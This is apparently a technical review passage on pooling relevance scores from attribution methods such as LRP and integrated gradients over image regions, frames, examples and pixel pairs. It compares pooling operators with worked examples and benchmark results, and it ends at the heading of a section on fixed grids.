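# Pooling Relevance Scores over Image Regions and Subgraphs

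## Relevance scores and what it means to pool them

An attribution method divides a single prediction of a trained model among the model's inputs, giving each pixel, word or atom a number called its relevance score. Relevance pooling then adds up these scores over groups of inputs. For example, it combines the thousands of scores for the pixels in a bird's head into one score for the head. Researchers have used pooling mostly on image classifiers and on networks that take graphs, such as molecules, as input.

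The running example is VGG-16, a widely used image classifier with 16 layers and 138 million weights. It accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network has 150,528 inputs. Suppose the image shows a rooster. One neuron in the last layer gives the score for the class "rooster", and an attribution method estimates how much each input value contributed to that score. The resulting list of numbers is too long for anyone to read, so people pool the contributions and usually view them as a heatmap.

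### What a relevance score measures

Relevance is easy to define for a linear model. If the output is $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, input $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this case as the pattern for harder ones. The scores add up to the output, apart from the constant $b$, and they depend on the particular input as well as on the weights. A positive score marks evidence for the class, and a negative score marks evidence against it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) show this with handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The blank space at the top of a 4 received strongly positive scores for the class "4" and negative ones for the class "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop.

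*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes relevance scores, which show what makes an image a car, from gradients, which show what would make it more or less of a car. In the linear model, the gradient for input $i$ is $w_i$ for every image, so an input with a large weight and a value of zero has a large gradient but no relevance.

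Relevance scores also depend on which output one explains. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) show a photograph containing a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles contributed positively to the raw score for "passenger car", but the locomotive contributed negatively to the log-odds of "passenger car" against all other classes. Pooling the scores over the locomotive would therefore have given a positive total for the first output and a negative total for the second, with the same image and network.

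### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A deep network mixes its inputs again at every layer, so the class score is not a simple sum of input contributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in the paper with the digits, works backwards from that score. It treats the score as the relevance of the output neuron and splits it among the neurons of the layer below, then splits each share in turn until it reaches the pixels.

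A single neuron is enough to show the mechanism. Say that relevance of 6 has reached a neuron which, during the prediction, received a contribution of 2 from one input and 1 from another. (A contribution is the activation of the input neuron times the weight of the connection.) The first input supplied two thirds of the total of 3, so it gets 4, and the second gets 2. In general, with $z_{ij}$ for the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $z_j$ for everything that neuron $j$ received,

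$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

The first formula splits the relevance of one upper neuron. The second adds up the shares that one lower neuron receives from all the neurons it feeds.

Negative contributions make this less tidy. With contributions of 3 and −1 the total is 2, and a relevance of 6 splits into 9 and −3: the input that pulled against the neuron gets negative relevance, and the other gets more than the whole. With 2 and −1.9 the total is only 0.1, and the shares are 120 and −114. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One adds a small stabilising term, ε, to the size of the denominator. The other, the αβ-rule, splits relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions and fixes the ratio between the two sides in advance. With their setting of α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs in both of these examples would receive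 12 and −6. (Later papers often write β with the opposite sign.)

Practitioners now seldom use one rule throughout a network. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe the usual combination: the basic rule or the ε-rule for the fully connected layers near the output, the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers, and often a "flat" rule, which spreads relevance evenly over a neuron's inputs, near the input. They ran VGG-16 on a picture of a dog and a cat. Applying one rule everywhere gave nearly the same heatmap for "Bernese mountain dog" as for "tiger cat", while the combination separated the animals. Using the flat rule in more of the lower layers made the map coarser, until it marked only the general area of each animal. The choice of LRP rules therefore affects granularity, the size of the units an explanation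 uses, even before scores are pooled.

### Integrated gradients and occlusion

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, for images usually a black one. It moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each input has travelled:

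$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x'+t(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

If a function of one input rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards, its gradient at $x=2$ is zero, which would suggest that the input does not matter. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in input, 2, gives the correct score of 1. In the paper's experiments, 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral. A drawback of a black baseline is that black pixels get a score of zero, whatever part they play in the picture.

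Occlusion is the simplest of the three methods. It covers a patch of the image, runs the network again, and uses the drop in the output as the patch's score. It needs no access to the inside of the network, but it is slow because every patch requires another run, and its scores need not add up to the output. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs and both equal 1, setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each input therefore scores 1, and the scores add up to 2, twice the output.

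In their review, Samek and colleagues measured about 204 explanations a second on VGG-16 for LRP, 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion with 32-by-32-pixel patches. Sundararajan and colleagues object, however, that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function, because the way it divides relevance depends on the network's wiring. Integrated gradients does not have this problem, and they show that it is the only method of its family to satisfy a short list of such requirements. This result is limited because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, every proof of this kind fixes the class of admissible methods and the path in advance.

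### Conservation, and where it leaks

Conservation is the property that the relevance scores add up to the model's output. In LRP it follows from the rule at the single neuron. If each neuron passes on exactly what it received, then each layer holds the same total as the layer above:

$$\sum_j R_j=\sum_j\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=\sum_i\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}=\sum_i R_i.$$

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares this property to Kirchhoff's first law, under which the current entering a circuit junction equals the current leaving it. Integrated gradients has a version of the property called completeness, where the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, $f(x')$ is usually near zero.

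In real networks the LRP sum is only approximately right, partly because most neurons add a constant, the bias, to what they receive. If the neuron from before has a bias of 1, its total becomes 4 instead of 3. The inputs then get 3 and 1.5, and the remaining 1.5 goes to the bias, which belongs to no pixel. With a bias of −1, the inputs get 6 and 3, which add up to 3 more than the relevance being shared out. The stabilising term also changes the sum. In the example with contributions of 2 and −1.9, an ε of 0.1 halves the shares to 60 and −57, which add up to 3, so half of the relevance is lost. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) recommends the αβ-rule for conserving relevance exactly. The rule does avoid the loss from the stabilising term, but in the formulas of Bach and colleagues some relevance still goes to the biases. Some of the loss is deliberate,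 since the ε-rule suppresses weak and contradictory contributions that would otherwise show up as noise in the heatmap.

Integrated gradients has a numerical error instead of these leaks. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to sum the scores, compare the total with the difference in output, and use more steps if the two disagree. The same check is worth making with LRP before pooling.

Conservation constrains only the total relevance, not how it is distributed among the inputs, so a rule can pass the check and still be useless. Bach and colleagues construct such a rule. It divides the output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions, so every input gets the same sign as the output, even those whose contributions had the opposite sign.

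### Pooling over a partition

Divide the features into groups that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Such a division is a partition, and the pooled score of a group $I$ is

$$R_I=\sum_{i\in I}R_i.$$

Pooling keeps conservation, and the proof takes two lines:

$$\sum_I R_I=\sum_I\sum_{i\in I}R_i$$
$$=\sum_i R_i.$$

The second line holds because every feature is in exactly one group. If groups overlapped, the sum would count some scores twice. Pooling also preserves errors, so if the sum of the pixel scores differs from the output by 5%, the sum of the pooled scores does too.

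Suppose a method splits an output of 10 among four pixels as 5, 3, 4 and −2. Grouping the first pixel with the second and the third with the fourth gives 8 and 2. Grouping the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives 9 and 1. Both groupings sum the same scores correctly, but they would give a reader somewhat different impressions of where the evidence lies.

Only some attribution methods give scores that it makes sense to add. Montavon and colleagues list LRP and simple Taylor decomposition (gradient times input, in the simplest case) as methods that allow pooling. They list deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two older ways of sending a signal back through a network, as methods that do not, because their values are not shares of any quantity. Squared gradients can be pooled because they add up to the squared length of the whole gradient, but a pooled value is then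 a share of how steeply the output varies around this image, not a share of the output itself.

### How the idea developed

Pooling was in use before it had a name. An LRP heatmap of a colour photograph already involves one round of pooling. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) obtains each pixel's relevance by pooling over its red, green and blue components, and Sundararajan and colleagues combine the colour channels in the same way for their pictures. For the rooster image, this reduces 150,528 scores to 50,176.

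Soon after LRP was introduced, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) pooled its scores over larger regions in *Analyzing Classifiers* to measure how far a classifier relies on an object and how far on its surroundings. They used photographs in which people had drawn a box around each object, and divided the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside. They compared a deep network with an older classifier, the Fisher vector, which summarises local texture over the whole image. The two were about equally good on boats, with an average precision of 77% for the network and 71% for the Fisher vector. But the heatmaps showed that most of the network's relevance lay on the boat, while most of the Fisher vector's lay on the water below it. The researchers acknowledge that the boxes are imprecise, since a box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle contains a lot of sky.

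Sundararajan and colleagues did something similar with a molecule in 2017. Their network took single atoms and pairs of atoms as features. Bonded pairs together accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%, which leaves 57% for the single atoms.

In the same year, Montavon and colleagues stated the general idea in a short passage on practical matters in their tutorial. When there are too many inputs to chart, one can coarsen the explanation by pooling relevance over groups of features, such as the colour channels or the object box. Elsewhere they pool a heatmap into four quadrants to follow how the explanation of a handwritten 2 changes as the digit slides across the image.

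The formula for partitions appears, with its proof, in an appendix to *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020). The need was greater there than anywhere else, because the method explains why a network finds two images similar and therefore scores pairs of pixels, one from each image. Two images of the size that VGG-16 accepts have about 2.5 billion such pairs. The review by Samek and colleagues then gave the technique a heading of its own, "Relevance Pooling", and extended it to groups of data points. For a group of features $I$ and a group of examples $G$,

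$$R_{I,G}=\sum_{n\in G}\sum_{i\in I}R_{i,n},$$

where $R_{i,n}$ is the relevance of feature $i$ in example $n$. They tried it on a network that predicts the strength of concrete, with the samples in three clusters and the features in two groups, the age of the concrete and everything about its composition. The whole data set came down to six numbers. Most of the pooled contributions were negative, those of age especially, but in one cluster the composition spoke for high strength.

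More recent work also pools over parts of the network itself. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) groups neurons within the layers of VGG-16 by clustering their activations, on the grounds that many of the network's channels (its learned feature detectors) are highly correlated, so scores for single channels can be too fine-grained.

### Graphs as inputs

Many of the groups in this field are parts of a graph. A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a set of nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule, and the connections between them. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing it. In every layer, the network aggregates the lists of each node's neighbours, typically by adding them, then uses learned weights to combine the result with the node's own list into a new list. After three layers, the numbers at a carbon atom depend on atoms up to three bonds away.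 A last step, often a sum over all the nodes, produces the prediction. Explaining such a network is harder than explaining VGG-16 because, as the review by Samek and colleagues notes, the table of connections enters at every layer instead of only at the first. Relevance therefore belongs to routes through the graph, known as walks, as much as to single nodes.

### Faithfulness and readability

Any explanation, pooled or not, is judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model uses, and its readability, which is how easily a person can understand it.

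The usual test of faithfulness is deletion. One removes features one at a time, from the highest relevance score to the lowest, and records the output after each removal. If the scores identify the features the network relies on, the output falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. Bach and colleagues ran the first version of this test for LRP on handwritten digits, turning black pixels white and white ones black. Flipping the most relevant pixels first sharply reduced the output for the correct digit and turned 3s into 8s. Flipping pixels with relevance near zero had much less effect. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the features in order of relevance, so a fast rise and a large area indicate faithful scores. Both tests apply to pooled scores if one removes or restores whole groups, though an image with holes in it may be unlike any of the network's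 training images.

Readability is harder to measure. In their review, Samek and colleagues use the size of the compressed heatmap file as a proxy, reasoning that a map with less information is easier to understand. For VGG-16, the average size was 698 bytes for occlusion, 1,828 for LRP and 5,795 for integrated gradients. File size measures clutter, but not whether the shapes in the map mean anything to the person looking at it.

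Pooling is difficult because these two standards conflict. Dividing the rooster image into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels gives a reader 49 numbers. Each number pools 3,072 of the original scores, so a reader can't tell whether the relevance was concentrated on the edge of the comb or spread thinly over the whole square, or whether large positive and negative scores cancelled. Larger squares make the result easier to read but hide more detail. A single group covering the whole image satisfies conservation as well as any other partition, but its pooled score is just the class score that needed explaining.

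## Choosing what to pool over and how to combine the scores

The same relevance scores can be pooled in many ways, and the choice should depend on the reader's question. Finding which part of a photograph a classifier relied on requires a score for each region, while finding when the evidence appeared in a video requires a score for each moment. After choosing the groups, one chooses an operator, the rule that turns the scores in a group into one number. Most people add the scores, but some use averages, maxima or sums of absolute values, which can rank the same regions in a different order.

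### From a question to a sum

The scores for a colour photograph form an array with three axes: height, width and colour channel. The question determines which axes to keep, and pooling sums over the rest. "Where is the evidence?" keeps height and width:

$$R_{h,w}=\sum_c R_{c,h,w}.$$

If a pixel on the rooster's comb has scores of 0.3 for red, −0.2 for green and 0.1 for blue, its pooled score is their sum, 0.2. An engineer who wants to know whether a network uses a camera's infrared channel at all would instead sum each channel's scores over all positions, which gives one number per channel.

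Other questions are about things in the picture, such as a boat and the water under it. No axis separates such things, so one has to group the positions by what they show.

### An object and its surroundings

To compare how much the Fisher vector and a deep network relied on context, Bach and colleagues used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. A network trained on tight crops of the objects would have had little context to use, so they ignored the boxes during training and cut large crops from the edges and centre of each image. With $P_{\text{in}}$ for the pixels inside the box and $P_{\text{out}}$ for those outside, their measure of context is

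$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{out}}}R_p}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{in}}}R_p}.$$

$\mu$ divides by area, so it compares densities of relevance, not amounts. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 10 of them in the box, and the relevance adds up to 5 inside the box and 5 outside. Half of the evidence came from the surroundings, but the average score is 0.5 per pixel inside the box and 0.056 outside, so $\mu$ is only 0.11. The sums are the better measure of how much of the output the context supplied, while the ratio of means is better for comparing photographs in which the objects take up different amounts of space.

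The ratio is also unreliable when scores have mixed signs. If strong positive and negative scores inside the box added up to 0.1 instead of 5, $\mu$ would rise from 0.11 to 5.6, even though the network was using the object heavily. Bach and colleagues describe the measure in terms of positive relevance, which avoids the cancellation.

Two groups are enough to measure context, but they can't show what the classifier used within the object. On sheep, the network had an average precision of 74% and the Fisher vector 50%, a gap the heatmaps may explain. The Fisher vector relied on the texture of the wool, with some positive relevance on the grass and some negative on a human face, while the network's relevance followed the outline of the animal. Wool and outline both lie inside the box, so $\mu$ would reflect the relevance on the grass but not the difference between using wool and using outline,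 which Bach and colleagues thought mattered most for accuracy.

### Frames and facial regions in a video

A video adds an axis for time. Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues (2026), in *Expresso-AI*, trained a network to estimate the severity of a person's depression from clips of the face. They explained it with DeepLift, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the difference backwards. Each clip has 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, or 602,112 scores. Summing over the colours leaves 200,704, enough for a heatmap of every frame. Summing over positions as well leaves 16, one per frame:

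$$R_t=\sum_c\sum_w\sum_h R_{t,c,w,h}.$$

With one relevance score per frame, the team could measure whether particular facial movements tended to occur in frames with high relevance. They detected the movements with software that recognizes "action units", a standard set of facial muscle movements. Nose wrinkling tended to occur in frames with high relevance for severe depression. Raised cheeks and raised corners of the mouth, which together make a genuine smile, showed the opposite pattern. A movement is often present in all 16 frames of a clip or in none, so a correlation within one clip means little. The team therefore averaged over many clips. They treat the findings as hypotheses and leave tests of statistical significance to later work.

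Moreno and colleagues also pooled over regions of the face, including the mouth, nose, eyes and eyebrows, and discarded the relevance outside them. They acknowledge that the pooled scores then no longer add up to the output. Adding one more group for everything else fixes this. That group could well have been informative here, because the heatmaps showed high relevance on headsets and microphones. Moreno and colleagues suspect that people wearing them in the training data were more likely to have depressive labels. A chart of only facial regions would either omit a headset's relevance or credit it to whatever region the headset overlapped.

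### Pooling over many examples

To study a model's general behavior rather than one prediction, one can also pool over examples, as long as a feature means the same thing in each of them. The last frame is comparable across video clips, and age is comparable across samples of concrete, but the pixel in row 100 and column 100 usually isn't comparable across photographs, because an object such as a rooster may appear anywhere in the picture. Bach and colleagues could average their heatmaps for landscape-format pictures of boats only because the water is nearly always at the bottom.

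Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, studied a network that recognises sports from clips of 16 frames. They applied a form of LRP to 1,000 videos, summed the relevance in each frame, and turned the sums into shares:

$$P_t=\frac{R_t}{\sum_{t'}R_{t'}}.$$

Then they averaged the shares over the videos. Dividing by the total before averaging keeps a clip with an output of 20 from counting ten times as much as one with an output of 2. The division works here because their version of LRP spreads relevance only along positive contributions in the hidden layers. With mixed signs, that total could come close to zero.

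The first and last of the 16 frames had larger shares of the relevance than those in the middle (equal shares would be 6.25% each). An untrained copy of the network showed the reverse pattern, because the middle frames have more connections to the output. The emphasis on the first and last frames therefore came from training. The team interprets this "border effect" as compensation for the short clip. To test this, they skipped frames so that the 16-frame input covered a longer stretch of video, and the effect shrank. Taking every second frame also raised the network's top-five accuracy by about one percentage point from a baseline of 60%, without retraining.

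LRP also assigned slightly more relevance on average to later frames than to earlier ones, but this pattern was less robust, since squared gradients showed the opposite trend. The bias toward later frames was strongest in clips from the very start of a video, which fits the team's guess that opening titles contain little useful information.

Samek and colleagues give a formula that pools scores over both groups of features and groups of examples. Their data on concrete strength show a problem with each kind of pooling. For one sample, a small network predicted low strength. Low cement content and below-average age lowered the prediction, and a large amount of blast-furnace slag, a by-product of iron-making, partly compensated. If one pools cement and slag into a single "composition" score, the two offset each other, and a reader may conclude that composition hardly mattered. Summing over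 examples gives large clusters large totals. A hundred samples with an average contribution of −1 sum to −100, while ten samples averaging −5 sum to only −50. Dividing each total by the number of samples makes the clusters comparable.

### Pairs of regions in two images

Explaining why a network finds two photographs similar requires another kind of group, a pair of pixels with one from each image. The similarity models in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* convert each image into a list of numbers, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. If each list had only one entry, 2 for the first image and 3 for the second, the similarity would be 6, and no part of the 6 would belong to either image alone. BiLRP, the paper's extension of LRP, therefore gives pixel $i$ in one image and pixel $i'$ in the other a joint score, $R_{ii'}$.

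To pool these scores, divide each image into regions. The score for a pair of regions is a double sum,

$$R_{II'}=\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{i'\in I'}R_{ii'},$$

and the total stays the same, as it does when one pools a single heatmap. Imagine two photographs of birds, each divided into head and wing. Let the pair head–head score 4, wing–wing 2, the first bird's head with the second bird's wing −1, and the remaining pair 0. The similarity is 5. Summing over the whole second image gives an ordinary heatmap of the first, with 3 for the head and 2 for the wing. This shows which parts of the first bird supported the similarity but no longer shows what they matched.

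Real images need heavy pooling because two images of 128 by 128 pixels have 268 million pairs of pixels. The researchers pooled over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves 256 blocks per image and 65,536 pairs of blocks. This is still too many to draw, so they left out the weak pairs and joined the others with coloured lines. In one pair of photographs, the lines led to a small white calf at the side of the first picture, although a person would expect the two large animals to match.

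Pooling can also save computation here. BiLRP obtains its scores by making one heatmap per image for each entry $m$ of the lists and multiplying them, so $R_{ii'}=\sum_m R_{im}R_{i'm}$. Since sums can change places, it follows that

$$R_{II'}=\sum_m\Big(\sum_{i\in I}R_{im}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i'\in I'}R_{i'm}\Big).$$

One can therefore pool the heatmaps of each image first and multiply afterwards. With lists of 100 entries, as in the paper's experiments, this requires 25,600 pooled numbers per image and avoids computing the 268 million pairs. The shortcut works for sums, but adding up absolute values or finding the largest score would require the individual pairs.

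### Which methods give scores that can be added

All these sums assume that the scores are parts of a common total. Of the methods that Montavon and colleagues list, LRP and simple Taylor decomposition produce such scores, but deconvolution and guided backpropagation do not. Doubling every value in a heatmap from either of the last two methods would leave the picture unchanged, and there would be no reason to prefer either set of values.

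Squared gradients sum to the squared norm of the gradient, but pooling them can mislead. For $f=3x_1+4x_2$ at $x_1=10$, $x_2=0$, the squared gradients are 9 and 16. If the two inputs are in different groups, the group containing $x_2$ gets 64% of the total, although the entire output of 30 comes from $x_1$.

Simple Taylor decomposition has a gap of its own. It chooses a reference input $\tilde{x}$ at which the output is zero and gives each feature the score

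$$R_i=\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x=\tilde{x}}(x_i-\tilde{x}_i).$$

This treats the function as a straight line between the two points, so no feature gets credit for the effect of curvature. With $f=x_1x_2$, an input of (2, 3) and a reference of (0, 0), both derivatives are zero at the reference. The output is 6, but both scores are 0, and any pooling of them gives 0. BiLRP's pairwise scores address the same difficulty, because all the relevance in a product comes from the combination of features. Montavon and colleagues show that gradient times input adds up exactly to the output for networks built from rectifiers (neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero) without biases, because scaling the input of such a network scales its output by the same factor.

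### Five operators on one heatmap

Suppose now that the scores do add up. The following heatmap has 16 pixels, and its scores sum to an output of 2.0:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3&-0.2&0.2\\0.4&0.2&0.3&-0.3\\0&0.1&0.1&0\\0.1&0&0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Pooling over the four quadrants gives these values:

| Quadrant | Sum | Mean | Sum of absolute values | Sum of positive scores | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
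| Top left | 1.4 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bottom left | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bottom right | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The top-left quadrant ranks first under every operator. The top-right quadrant ranks last by sum and mean because its scores cancel exactly, but second by the other three operators because those scores are among the strongest in the image.

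Both rankings are valid because they measure different things. The sum measures the top-right quadrant's net contribution, and the sum of absolute values measures the total size of its pixels' contributions, regardless of sign. If the model were linear, replacing the whole quadrant with a neutral patch would leave the output at 2.0, as the sum of 0 implies, but replacing only its two negative pixels would raise the output to 2.5. Someone checking whether a classifier ignores a hospital's stamp on an X-ray needs the sum of absolute values, because a stamp whose scores sum to zero may still be affecting the prediction.

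A region's share of the total also depends on the operator. The sums add up to the output, 2.0, while the positive scores add up to 2.5 and the absolute values to 3.0. The top-left quadrant's share is therefore 70% by sum, 56% by positive scores and 47% by absolute values. A region's maximum, which isn't a share of any total, depends on a single pixel. This makes it useful for finding a small, strong clue but unreliable when that pixel may be an artefact.

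The order of the steps also matters. "Positive part" can mean dropping the negative scores and then adding, which gives 0.5 for the top-right quadrant, or adding and then replacing a negative total with zero, which gives 0. Absolute values have the same ambiguity, but plain sums don't, because adding the pixel scores within each row and then adding the row totals gives the same result as adding all the pixel scores at once.

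### Keeping positive and negative relevance apart

The best protection against cancellation is to report two numbers for each group, one for its positive scores and one for its negative scores:

$$R_I^+=\sum_{i\in I}\max(0,R_i),\qquad R_I^-=\sum_{i\in I}\min(0,R_i).$$

The top-right quadrant then has 0.5 and −0.5, and the bottom-left has 0.2 and 0. Each region needs two numbers instead of one, but adding them gives the ordinary sum, and subtracting the second from the first gives the sum of absolute values. Over the whole image, the positive parts add up to 2.5 and the negative parts to −0.5, which together give the output of 2.0.

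Smaller groups are a less reliable way to prevent cancellation. Splitting the top-right quadrant into its two rows gives pooled scores of 0 and 0, and splitting it into its two columns gives 0.1 and −0.1, which is hardly better. Cancellation disappears only when the borders separate the positive scores from the negative ones, and there is no particular reason to expect this of borders that follow the picture.

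One has to separate positive and negative scores before the first round of pooling, or some information is lost. For example, the pixel on the rooster's comb has channel scores of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, so its positive part is 0.4 and its negative part is −0.2. If one adds the channels first, the pixel contributes 0.2 to the region's positive total and nothing to its negative total.

Some cancellation is useful, however, because gradient-based heatmaps of deep networks contain a lot of noise, meaning small scores whose signs are more or less random. If each of the 3,072 scores in a square of 32 by 32 pixels is noise with a size of 0.01 and a random sign, their sum will typically lie within about 0.55 of zero, while their absolute values add up to 30.7. In a noisy map, absolute sums therefore mostly measure area, and the positive and negative parts both grow large without meaning much. If both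 parts are large in a region of plain sky, they are more likely to reflect noise than strong conflicting evidence. Computing the two parts for some regions that should not matter provides a baseline for comparison.

### The effect of size

Even when all scores are positive, sum and mean can rank two groups in opposite orders if the groups differ in size. Eight pixels with a score of 0.1 each sum to 0.8, and two pixels with 0.3 each sum to 0.6, so the larger group ranks higher by sum but lower by mean (0.1 versus 0.3).

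In real images, regions differ much more in size. A sky of 10,000 pixels with a relevance of 0.001 each has the same sum, 10, as a rooster's comb of 100 pixels with 0.1 each. The sum is the right score for showing how the network's output divides among the parts of the scene, but the mean is better for finding the decisive detail, since it scores the comb a hundred times higher than the sky.

Loose borders can lower a region's mean. Adding eight pixels with a score of zero to the group of eight leaves its sum at 0.8 but halves its mean to 0.05. The loose box around a climbing aeroplane lowers its mean in the same way. Sums are more stable when a region includes empty margins, but they depend on how finely the image is divided. Dividing the sky into ten parts gives each part a sum of 1, so the comb then ranks far above any piece of sky, although the scores have not changed. The method for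 drawing the borders therefore affects a ranking by sum even if it doesn't use the relevance scores.

The quadrants above are all the same size, so the mean is the sum divided by four, and ranking them by either gives the same order. For groups of unequal size, reporting the sum and the number of pixels lets the reader calculate the mean as well.

### How much the operator changes a measured result

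Osman, Arras and Samek (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, measured how the choice of operator affects real heatmaps. They pooled over colour channels, for which they found no agreed method in the literature. To know where the relevance should lie, they used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a grey background. The scenes were modelled on CLEVR, a data set for testing whether networks can answer questions about images. They kept only questions about a single object, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, which left 39,761 questions about 10,000 images, each with an exact mask of the object in question. The Relation Network they studied answered 98.2% of the questions correctly.

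They scored each heatmap in two ways. Mass accuracy is the relevance inside the mask divided by the relevance in the whole image. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the *k* highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where *k* is the number of pixels in the mask. The average mask covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a uniform heatmap would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03.

The table gives the average results for the questions the network answered correctly. Each operator turns a pixel's three channel scores into one non-negative number.

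| Operator | Integrated gradients, mass | LRP, mass | Integrated gradients, rank | LRP, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Sum of squares | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Sum, with negative results set to zero | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

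The sum of squares raises the mass accuracy of integrated gradients from about 0.4 to 0.68, and that of LRP from about 0.55 to 0.80. Squaring makes strong scores stronger relative to weak ones, and the strong scores tend to lie on the object, so mass accuracy rises even though the explanations have not improved. For example, if 10 object pixels have 0.3 each and 30 background pixels have 0.1 each, the object holds half of the relevance before squaring and three quarters after. Taking the square root afterwards removes nearly all of the gain in mass accuracy but keeps the pixels in the same order, so the rank accuracies in the second and third rows are identical.

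In the last row, negative totals are set to zero. For integrated gradients, this lowers rank accuracy from 0.47 in the row above to 0.34, probably because many pixels on the right object have negative totals, and setting them to zero ranks them below any background pixel with even a slightly positive total. For LRP, the last three rows agree in every column because Osman and colleagues used a rule that passes on only positive contributions, so there were no negative scores to treat differently.

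Which method looks better can depend on the operator, so comparing methods with a single operator can be misleading. When the mask covers all the objects in the scene instead of one, integrated gradients has a mass accuracy of 0.97 with the sum of squares, compared with 0.90 for LRP. With each of the other five operators, LRP is ahead by 0.01 to 0.06.

Other settings, such as the baseline image, matter just as much. Integrated gradients scored 0.68 with a grey baseline set to the average colour of the training data. With a black baseline, its best mass accuracy was 0.26, about the same as plain gradient times input.

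The team later added 100,000 complex questions to the benchmark, now called CLEVR-XAI. They compared eleven attribution methods and ten channel-pooling operators, some of which set negative channel scores to zero before combining the rest, and chose the best operator for each method and measure. Taking the largest absolute value gave the best rank accuracy for every method that has channels to pool. For mass accuracy, the best operator was the sum of squares for LRP and the sum of squared positive scores for integrated gradients. With these operators and a better LRP rule at the input layer, LRP reached 0.85 in mass accuracy and 0.72 in rank accuracy on the simple questions, compared with 0.71 and 0.53 for integrated gradients.

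These figures depend on the assumption that the network uses an object's pixels to answer questions about it. The team tested this with questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object's pixels, and the scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. However, the masks leave out shadows, which a network could use to recognise shapes. Both measures also assess where relevance is located, not what share of the output it represents. Guided backpropagation, for example, has a mass accuracy of 0.58 in the same comparison, although its values are not parts of any total.

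Tuning is the more serious limitation in practice. The team could pick the operator that scored best because they had masks showing the right answer, but a person explaining a prediction about an ordinary photograph has none. Squaring makes almost any heatmap look cleaner, even one concentrated on the wrong object. In one CLEVR-XAI example, the network mistook a brown cylinder for the yellow ball in the question, and mass accuracy was zero for every method. Each pool in these experiments also held only three numbers, while image regions hold thousands, which leaves far more room for scores to cancel and for a few extreme values to dominate.

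## Dividing an image into regions

Attribution methods do not divide an image into regions, so pooling scores over regions requires another way to set the borders. People who explain image classifiers usually start with a fixed grid and switch to superpixels when the grid cuts across things they care about. If superpixels also fail, regions can come from the network's activations or a separate segmentation model.

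Much of the evidence about borders comes from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which scores regions without pooling anything. LIME divides the image into regions, makes hundreds or thousands of copies with random regions blanked out, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which regions were visible, and each region's weight in that model is its score. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) showed that as the number of copies grows, these scores approach fixed values, which are similar to the sum of integrated gradients over each region. Experiments with LIME are therefore some evidence about pooled scores, although the similarity is only approximate.

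### Fixed grids

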